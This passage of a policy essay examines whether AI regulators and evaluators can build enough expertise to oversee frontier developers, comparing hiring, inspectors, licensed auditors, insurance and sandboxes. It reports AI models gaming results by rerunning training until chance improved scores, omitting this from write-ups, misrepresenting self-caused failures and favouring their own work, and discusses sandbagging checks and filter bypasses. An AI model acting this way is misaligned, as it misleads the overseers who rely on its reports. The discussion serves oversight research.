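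Legislators deliberately built in much of this delay to give companies time to prepare. The dates show how long developers can operate before the law applies to them, but they are a poor measure of how long officials take to understand a new technique. Some officials will have understood o1 well before 2026, while others may still not understand it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a rare example of a delay in expert judgement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out four days later. Anthropic was already replacing the models METR had reviewed, though the review may still be useful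 because a new model does not always require overseers to relearn how to do their jobs.

By the test above, the EU's legal process was clearly slower than the technology. The case that expert evaluators are too slow is much weaker, since their delays are closer to months than years.

### Why the lag might be permanent

Pay is the most obvious reason to expect a permanent lag. Developers can pay far more than governments, so overseers can hire fewer people and lose a larger share of them. A government could solve this by paying more, at least for a small team. Money alone would not solve the other two problems, secrecy and automated research.

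Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the outside world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. An outsider can study a technique only once a developer has published it, sold a product that uses it or agreed to explain it. METR's team at Anthropic saw a great deal of private information, but the company removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, and a safety-minded overseer might share it, but the cuts left two or three evaluators with knowledge they could not pass on to the rest of the field.

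Secrecy matters less when the developer is also unsure what its own evidence means. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were about as unsure as METR's how to make sense of it as a whole. On such questions, an overseer with full access might be only slightly behind the developer.

Automated AI research would be the most serious of the three, because developers would then change their methods faster than people can learn them. If knowledge in the model above goes out of date in step with AI progress, and that progress doubles in speed, an agency that used to keep 70 per cent of its useful knowledge each year would keep 49 per cent (70 per cent of 70 per cent). The ceiling would fall from 45 to about 33, even if the agency hired as many people as before.

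METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica adds that its researchers found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes three futures that the company considers possible: progress stalls; AI does most of the development while people choose the direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 100,000; or AI systems design their own successors. Anthropic points out that even the last of these could not speed up some things, such as elections and the long-term effects of medicines. Nor could it speed up much of what overseers do, since a parliament needs time to debate a law and a company has a right to answer an accusation before it pays a fine.

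There is much less evidence that AI can take over whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of specialised computing each and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper still fell short of its improvement.

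This early trial was built around one paper and used models from the summer. Its result is compatible with Anthropic's 26 per cent, because a model can lead thousands of separate tasks while people decide which projects are worth doing and whether the results are real. Research can also accelerate long before it is fully automated. The trial is evidence against the view that AI research has already moved beyond human understanding, but it is little reassurance about the next few years, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

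### Few companies, and people who move between them

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, whereas an aviation or medicines regulator watches hundreds, so the task is smaller than the general argument about accelerating technology suggests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that, in the first half of 2026, a single evaluator studied internal models at four companies. The evaluator's later assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Assessing each of the four companies twice a year at that scale would take a little over four full-time staff.

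Such a team can do useful work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, with too few responses and overly coarse questions. To spot these flaws, METR needed good judgement about surveys more than the ability to build frontier models.

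However, four people could cover only one subject, and only while the companies cooperated. The leading companies are also not the only source of danger, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI tested one of these models, GLM 5.3, on the Firefox web browser. Without human help, the model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Watching a few companies is a good way for an overseer to learn what will soon be possible, but it won't reveal who is using an open-weight model or for what.

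Knowledge also moves with people. A researcher who leaves a developer for a government institute brings unpublished knowledge that colleagues can learn. In the model, such a recruit might count for more than one expert-equivalent. But this knowledge starts to go out of date when the researcher leaves, and developers' higher pay attracts people in the opposite direction. The evidence for this reply is mostly individual careers, such as Mikita Balesni's, which show that people take knowledge with them but not which side gains more.

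### Can overseers use AI to catch up?

If AI makes developers faster, it could also speed up the people who check their work. In the most relevant test, Epoch AI tried to hand over its own staff's jobs to AI models. Its staff collect data about AI, plan and run experiments, and present the results, much like analysts at a government testing institute.

In the round of tests published in November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on a detailed marking scheme, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. Benchmark scores were therefore a poor guide to which model would be more useful in the office. The models also preferred their own work to better work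 by humans, which is a problem if they are used to check other AI systems.

The 65 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, given the results of an earlier round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a manager would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis and worst on tasks that called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, whereas AISI's researchers had corrected a similar flaw when they found it in their own tests.

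Overseers should also expect AI assistants to overstate their results. In Owen and Bye's trial, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their own reasoning indicated that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs. An agency that used such a model would need staff able to catch this, so it would still depend on the expertise it had hoped to do without.

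AI can nevertheless help a great deal with work that no human team could do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automatic monitoring flags around 100,000 records of its agents' work each week and sends about 50 of the most urgent to human reviewers. The reviewers depend on the system's ranking, so an overseer would want to test it by reading a random sample of the records the system did not send. METR relied on AI in a similar way when investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, and caught some of the model's errors only late.

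If AI doubled what each expert could do, the ceiling in the model would rise from 45 to 91, the same gain as from doubling the number of hires. That would help, but there would still be a ceiling. AI would help more if it kept the experts' knowledge up to date, for example by explaining new research to them quickly and correctly. But developers would get the same benefits, and they can use their most capable models before anyone else.

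Governments also have to adopt the tools. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in using AI, and that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond to the dangers of advanced AI. It proposes simpler purchasing rules, better digital infrastructure and more technical staff, among other remedies, which suggests that the obstacles are mostly ordinary administrative ones. The paper's argument is about the government as a whole, and a specialist centre such as CAISI, whose job is to test models, should be well ahead of the average department.

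Forethought also warns that a government which has neglected AI might rush to adopt it after a crisis, without the people to do so safely. The danger would be greater for an overseer, because it might buy its tools from the companies it supervises. METR's assessment of Anthropic and its investigation at OpenAI both relied partly on free use of each company's own models.

### Is political will the real bottleneck?

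A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that expertise is the wrong thing to worry about, because governments already know enough to act and choose not to. The sceptic could point to CAISI's budget of $10 million a year, which reflects priorities rather than a shortage of knowledge, and to the EU's compute threshold, which stayed the same after experts told the Commission it was out of date. When the White House asked developers to withhold their models from Britain's AISI, the institute's expertise made no difference.

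One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether the overseer understood the problem at the time. In those three cases somebody did, so the obstacle was will or legal authority. By contrast, when AISI's tests used low token limits, the institute wanted accurate results and was free to change its methods, but it first had to discover how much its usual limit was distorting the results.

The dispute over Fable 5 is the best evidence against the sceptic. The American government had enough political will to force the model off the market, but it had no agreed way to judge whether the bypass justified doing so. More will would not have helped officials decide that. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster also thought that political support alone would not have been enough.

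Political will also matters because a government can slow the technology as well as help its overseers learn faster. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development so that society and safety research can catch up. In the model, a slowdown would reduce the share of knowledge that goes out of date each year, which would raise the ceiling without extra hiring. Agreeing on a slowdown would take a great deal of political will, and experts would need to be in place before it began to check that every developer had complied.

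Political will can appear in weeks, but expertise takes longer. Even in the simple model, where recruits are useful from their first day, an agency that starts from nothing needs three years of steady hiring to reach four-fifths of its ceiling of 45.

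## Which arrangements could give overseers the expertise they lack?

Building an expert agency through steady hiring takes years, so governments and researchers have also proposed other arrangements. An agency can borrow experts, license private firms to do the checking, station inspectors inside AI companies, or require developers to supply more of the evidence. Overseers may lack skilled people, money, access to models and records, or knowledge of the latest techniques, and few arrangements relieve more than one or two of these shortages. Most also rely on people who have worked for AI developers or may do so later, which adds to the risk of capture.

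### Hiring experts

Britain's AISI built a technical team in under two years by paying more, recruiting faster and accepting almost any nationality for technical jobs. The American government would have to change more of its rules to do the same. In 2025 the maximum salary was $195,200 for ordinary federal jobs and $250,600 on the senior scale, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute supports the Trump administration and mainly wants agencies to use more AI, but it took these figures from official pay tables. AISI has advertised a job worth at least $310,000, which CAISI could not match without special permission.

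American agencies can already skip most of the usual hiring procedures for technical AI staff, under an exception that runs through 2028. The institute thinks it is harder to attract good candidates than to process their applications. Besides accepting lower pay, recruits from industry may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. An overseer can hardly drop that rule, since its staff would then profit when the companies they test succeed.

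The institute proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal procedures and pay scales, as the Pentagon already can for some specialists. It also wants Congress to help fund Tech Force, a programme that places groups of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. Low pay evidently doesn't deter everybody, but expressing interest requires no commitment and is little indication of how many of these people could test a frontier model.

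Short terms are a poor fit for oversight. In the simple model of an agency's expertise, putting everyone on two-year terms would lower the ceiling from 45 expert-equivalents to about 31. Higher pay helps keep people as well as attract them, so an overseer would probably gain more from a few well-paid permanent posts than from a larger number of fellowships.

Opening jobs to foreigners would help the EU most, because its AI Office can hire only EU citizens. The main drawback is security, since evaluators handle unreleased models and dangerous findings, and governments find it harder to vet recent arrivals.

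### Borrowing experts

A secondment, in which an employee of one organisation works temporarily for another, can give an agency someone who knows what developers are currently doing. Von Knebel points to existing schemes in Britain, Singapore and Canada. Canada's government wants to bring in 50 outside leaders from technology, finance and other fields. He warns that secondments can increase an agency's dependence on industry if its own staff learn nothing from them, and he recommends that agencies make teaching an explicit part of each one.

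The America First Policy Institute suggests going further with a reserve of technologists who would work for the Pentagon for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. That might suit a project to modernise military software, but it would be a bad way to staff an overseer, because an engineer could spend one week examining a competitor's unreleased model and the next building their own employer's. An existing federal scheme lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits instead, which can avoid much of this conflict of interest.

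Expert panels are cheaper and quicker to set up. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. State officials consulted four outside experts and published their recommendations on 18 November, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

The EU's 60-member Scientific Panel has a more permanent role. It alerts the AI Office to dangerous models and advises on how to evaluate general-purpose models and which ones pose systemic risk. Members must be independent of AI providers, but they can keep their university jobs. Part-time members can spot a worrying result or criticise a test, but they can't spend weeks reading transcripts. The panel has little track record so far.

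A panel's advice also depends on who sits on it. The Commission's earlier expert group on AI ethics had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. Von Knebel reports that the group removed proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its guidelines, and that industry representatives wanted a "positive vision". The group had enough technical knowledge, but industry held too many of the seats.

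### Charging developers

Governments can make the companies they oversee pay for the oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget this way, and the FDA used fees to hire its extra drug reviewers. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual net income for their supervision. The AI Act contains no such charge for general-purpose models.

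Even a levy of 0.01 per cent of turnover would raise more than €30 million from Alphabet alone, since its annual turnover exceeds €300 billion. That is about two-thirds of the AI Office's 2025 budget. The office could spend the money on staff and on computing for the expensive tests that AISI found most informative. But money would not remove the nationality rule or shorten recruitment.

The payers may also want something in return. The FDA's fees, for example, came with review deadlines and limits on how the agency could spend the money. In frontier AI, a handful of companies would provide most of the income, and losing one could cause a budget shortfall. Legislators could limit the companies' influence by fixing the fee formula in law and letting the agency spend the money on any part of its work. They would also have to draft carefully. In 2025 an EU court annulled the platform fees for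 Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act.

### Stationing inspectors inside companies

Since the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, usually at least two per site. They walk through the plant, read its records and question its staff, and the commission limits how long each can stay at one plant. A resident inspector at an AI company could follow training runs, read internal test results and attend the meetings where managers decide whether to release a model. That would give overseers more of the access they lack, and inspectors would learn new techniques before the company published them.

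California may adopt a similar arrangement. A bill called the Assure Act would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 7 December 2026). The closest thing to a trial so far is METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which produced a useful assessment but left the evaluators with evidence they could not share.

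Placing three inspectors at each of four companies would take 12 people, a third of the EU safety unit's staff. They would need support from colleagues, because three people can't be expert in all of hacking, biology and model training. Nuclear inspectors, for example, can call on specialists from their regional offices.

Inspectors who work on site can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining at that spot. Acid deposits had been building up for years, although resident inspectors worked at the plant. Ten years later, traders in JPMorgan's London office lost about $6 billion, although American regulators had dozens of examiners stationed at the bank. The bank had told the examiners little about the trades, and they had failed to follow up on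 the signs they got.

Resident inspectors are also especially prone to cultural capture, because they spend more time with the company's staff than with their own colleagues. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. Employees of the bank told him that examiners had deferred too much to the banks they supervised. Rotating inspectors reduces this risk, but each new inspector has to learn the company from scratch.

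### Licensing private overseers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. The government would first decide which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a particular kind of harm. It would then license private regulators that showed they could achieve those outcomes, and the law would require developers to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that fell short.

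Private regulators could pay market salaries, which directly addresses the shortage of skilled people. The government could leave the technical details to them, but it would still have to measure the outcomes. Measuring outcomes could work for frequent harms, such as fraud, because officials could compare one regulator's clients with another's. It works badly for rare disasters, because a strict regulator and a careless one might have identical records for years before one of the careless regulator's clients caused a catastrophe.

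Competition may even reward leniency, because developers would choose who regulates them. Credit rating agencies are a worrying precedent. The US government gave a few agencies official status, and the sellers of financial products paid them for ratings. Von Knebel says the agencies lobbied for rules that kept out competitors, and that the resulting oligopoly contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Clark's company would also be a customer in the market he proposes, although that doesn't make his argument wrong.

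American legislators have adopted part of the idea. They call the private bodies independent verification organisations, and most of the new laws deal with who may check a developer but set no outcomes to achieve.

| Place | Status in early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Law since April 2026 | Orders a study of a possible framework |
| Connecticut | The legislature passed a bill in May 2026 | Would create a voluntary pilot |
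| Illinois | Law since July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year |
| California | Law since September 2026 | Requires the state to set criteria for verification organisations by January 2028 |
| US Congress | A bill and a separate draft, neither of them law | Would create federal systems of independent verification |

Much of the information about these measures comes from their supporters. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, announced the Virginia law as the first to advance the idea (Fathom, 2026), but the law only requires a state commission to evaluate it. Fathom also welcomed the Connecticut bill. It called the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, the most complete federal framework yet (Fathom, 2026). The separate federal draft would require large developers to hire government-licensed verification organisations, according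 to DLA Piper (2026).

Illinois has done the most to give overseers the expertise they lack. Its law requires auditors to be independent and suitably experienced, and gives them access to the material they need. But it can't increase the number of auditors, so developers will have to choose from the few that exist.

California has started by defining the profession of AI auditing. Newsom signed two laws on 9 September, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as verification organisations. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB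 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to use one.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one would have given certified developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care, and so a strong reason to seek certification. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not accept it as proof. A California Assembly analysis of another version describes audits that would have measured a model against an "advanced safety standard". The law now defines an audit as a check of the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law, so a firm skilled at checking management systems could do much of the work.

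The agency will also need its own expertise to recognise a competent applicant. SB 813 requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their knowledge would be valuable, but including the engineers means that developers' employees will help decide what makes a good auditor.

The law may soon become stricter. The November recommendations would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. California could therefore make audits compulsory before it settles who is qualified to perform them. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026)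 reported in October that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

### Making developers prove safety

An overseer needs fewer testers if developers must produce the evidence themselves. Drug companies, for example, pay for the clinical trials that the FDA reviews. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes a mild version of this approach. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that the law lets developers design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the means to verify what developers say. A stricter law would forbid developers to release a model until they had shown it was safe enough.

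If a developer wants to show that its model will not help criminals break into computers, the regulator has to know where the evidence could be weak, but it doesn't have to repeat every test.

| The developer's evidence | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|
| Nobody got past the safety filter in 3,000 attempts | Whether the testers were as skilled as real attackers, and what success rate the result still allows |
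| Without the filter, the model failed the hardest tasks | How many tokens the model had, and whether more would have changed the result |
| The model did not hide its abilities | How to tell from its reasoning whether it suspected a test |
| The tested model is the one on sale | Which changes to the model, its tools or its filters would make the tests out of date |

The first row uses the same statistics as the boiler agent's test run. After 3,000 independent attempts without a success, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If criminals made a million attempts a month, as many as 1,000 could still succeed. The calculation also assumes that criminals use the same methods as the testers, so one new technique, like the one Amazon's researchers found for Fable 5, would invalidate the figure.

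Assessing the other rows requires architectural knowledge. Without it, a regulator could only check that the developer had filled in every part of the form. The regulator also needs a defence against information capture, because developers choose which tests to report. The FDA's statisticians address a similar problem by reanalysing companies' raw trial data. An AI regulator could similarly ask for full transcripts and rerun a small random sample of the tests.

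### Liability and insurance

Legislators could instead make developers pay for the harm their models cause and leave them to work out how to prevent it. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, so a court wouldn't have to decide what a careful developer would have done. It would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which can be difficult when a criminal used several tools.

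Insurance could add expertise. In 1866, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which insured boilers and sent its own engineers to inspect them because preventing explosions saved it money. An insurer of AI developers would have the same reason to hire good evaluators, and could charge careless developers higher premiums.

Boiler insurers could learn from frequent explosions of similar machines, but insurers of frontier AI have few past claims to study, and the models keep changing. In late 2025 some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude many AI-related claims from business policies, which suggests they did not yet know how to price the risk.

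Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, because the company cannot pay more than it owns. In 1957 Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. That law helped the industry grow, but nuclear plants still needed a regulator. Liability and insurance seem better suited to frequent, moderate harms, and using them there could free overseers' own experts to work on the rest.

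The European Commission withdrew its proposal for special AI liability rules in 2025, according to Ahern (2025) in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. She suggests compulsory insurance for the narrower purpose of compensating people harmed during supervised trials.

### Learning from supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The company gets advice on the law, and officials see firsthand how the product works. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one of the first in 2016 for financial technology. The AI Act requires every EU country to have a sandbox for AI, originally by 2 August 2026.

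Sandboxes take a lot of staff time because officials have to supervise each company closely. Ahern argues that an AI sandbox needs specialists in technology, product safety and fundamental rights, who must also work with the regulators of data protection, competition and other fields. Spain, the first EU country to open one under the Act, accepted only 12 of the 44 applicants in its first round. Ahern cites the World Bank's experience that financial sandboxes directly help a few chosen firms, while advice centres can help many more small firms. Von Knebel adds that a programme often costs at least six figures.

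An agency therefore needs many of the experts it lacks before it can learn much this way. The benefit is also uncertain. Researchers have found that financial technology firms attract more investment after a country opens a sandbox, but that doesn't show what the officials learned, and Ahern notes that there is little evidence on whether sandboxes work. Spain plans to publish technical guides based on its trials, which should at least preserve some of the knowledge and share it with other companies.

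Frontier developers have little reason to join sandboxes. The AI Act's other requirements still apply during the trial, although companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid fines under the Act. Participants receive a report on what they did, which may speed up a later conformity assessment but does not create a presumption that the product complies. Many companies also worry about revealing trade secrets or serious defects. Sandboxes will probably teach officials more about products such as medical software than about the most capable models. That could still be useful, since the regulators of particular industries have the least AI expertise.

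Developers can also choose which country's sandbox to apply to. They may prefer one with a reputation for being easy, and officials competing for applicants may become less willing to ask awkward questions.

### Testing together

National institutes can share their expertise by testing models jointly. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025 institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Britain and Japan, tested AI agents in different languages. Their main aim was to improve their methods, for example by comparing how they judged an agent's actions. A small institute could contribute knowledge of a language that few people at AISI speak, and learn how to run the rest of the test.

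Many countries could use help with technical evaluation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference is Chinese-led, and its contributors include Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as well as foreign academics. It calls for comparable tests and shared tools, which is close to what the Western institutes already do among themselves.

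Joint testing saves money and makes a strange result easier to spot, but the teams should test a model separately before they compare findings, to avoid shared mistakes. Political disputes are harder to guard against. Even a close partnership did not protect AISI's access to American models in September 2026.

### Keeping borrowed expertise independent

The author notes in *Trust but Verify* show how closely government, research and industry overlap. By the time the report was published, one of its writers had joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another had joined Anthropic. A member of its advisory group had gone to OpenAI. The report disclosed all these moves, and nothing suggests that they changed its conclusions. But a government that excluded everyone with such connections would have few experts left.

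Research on the revolving door between regulators and industry gives mixed results. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness showed that they knew their job. That would give an ambitious official good reason to be strict. But other evidence shows that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more favourable to industry in their last year in office. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann also found that American patent examiners approved more applications from the firms that later hired them. The danger seems greatest when officials can do favours for a particular future employer, and frontier AI has only a few companies they could join.

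A common safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for the companies they oversaw. Von Knebel recommends at least two years. If 30 per cent of an expert's knowledge goes out of date each year, only 49 per cent would still be current after two years away from frontier AI. This loss makes the expert less valuable to the company, which is partly the aim, but it also makes the government job less attractive. An agency could pay people during the cooling-off period, or ban them only from dealing with their former colleagues.

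A cheaper option is to disclose every substantive meeting between regulators and companies, as von Knebel suggests. He also describes two Peruvian regulators that publish a table of the comments they receive, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Outsiders can then see whose arguments the regulators accept, although disclosure doesn't stop officials from agreeing with the companies.

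The strongest evidence concerns private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there. For some plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution.

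SB 813 has much weaker safeguards. Developers may choose and pay their own verification organisations at market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. A verifier that criticises its client could still lose next year's contract. The law also requires the agency to consider whether a verifier depends on the client for its operations, but it doesn't specify whether free computing would count. That matters because METR relied on free model use from OpenAI when it investigated the company, as The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) noted.

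California could copy most of the Gujarat system by collecting the fees itself and assigning the auditors. But there may be too few qualified auditors for random assignment to make much difference, and a second team can check a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about what a model might do. The Gujarat experiment also introduced its main changes together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most.

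Alternating between overseers is another way to expose leniency. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks. Economists found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks. Differences in how much weight examiners gave to the local economy, and to some extent in their resources, explained more of the gap. An overseer can therefore be too lenient without being corrupt, and a second examiner helps in either case.

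### Matching arrangements to shortages

| Arrangement | Shortage it relieves most | What the overseer must still supply | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay and open hiring | Skilled permanent staff | Legal access to models | Recruits who later leave for developers |
| Secondments | Knowledge of current techniques | Permanent staff who can learn from the visitors | Divided loyalties |
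| Expert panels | Specialist advice at short notice | Staff who know what to ask | Too many members from industry |
| Fees on developers | Money for staff and computing | Freedom to hire the right people | Conditions that suit the payers |
| Resident inspectors | Access, and knowledge of unpublished techniques | Specialists to support them | Too much sympathy for the company |
| Licensed private overseers | Skilled people at market pay | The ability to judge the private overseers | Leniency towards paying clients |
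| Proof of safety from developers | People to run tests | The ability to find gaps in the evidence | Evidence that the developer has selected |
| Liability and insurance | Staff to write and enforce detailed rules | Courts that can trace harm to a model | Losses too large for anyone to pay |
| Sandboxes | Practical experience, mainly for industry regulators | A great deal of staff time | Favouritism and competition to be lenient |
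| Joint testing | Methods and specialised skills | Staff who can take part | Shared mistakes and political disputes |
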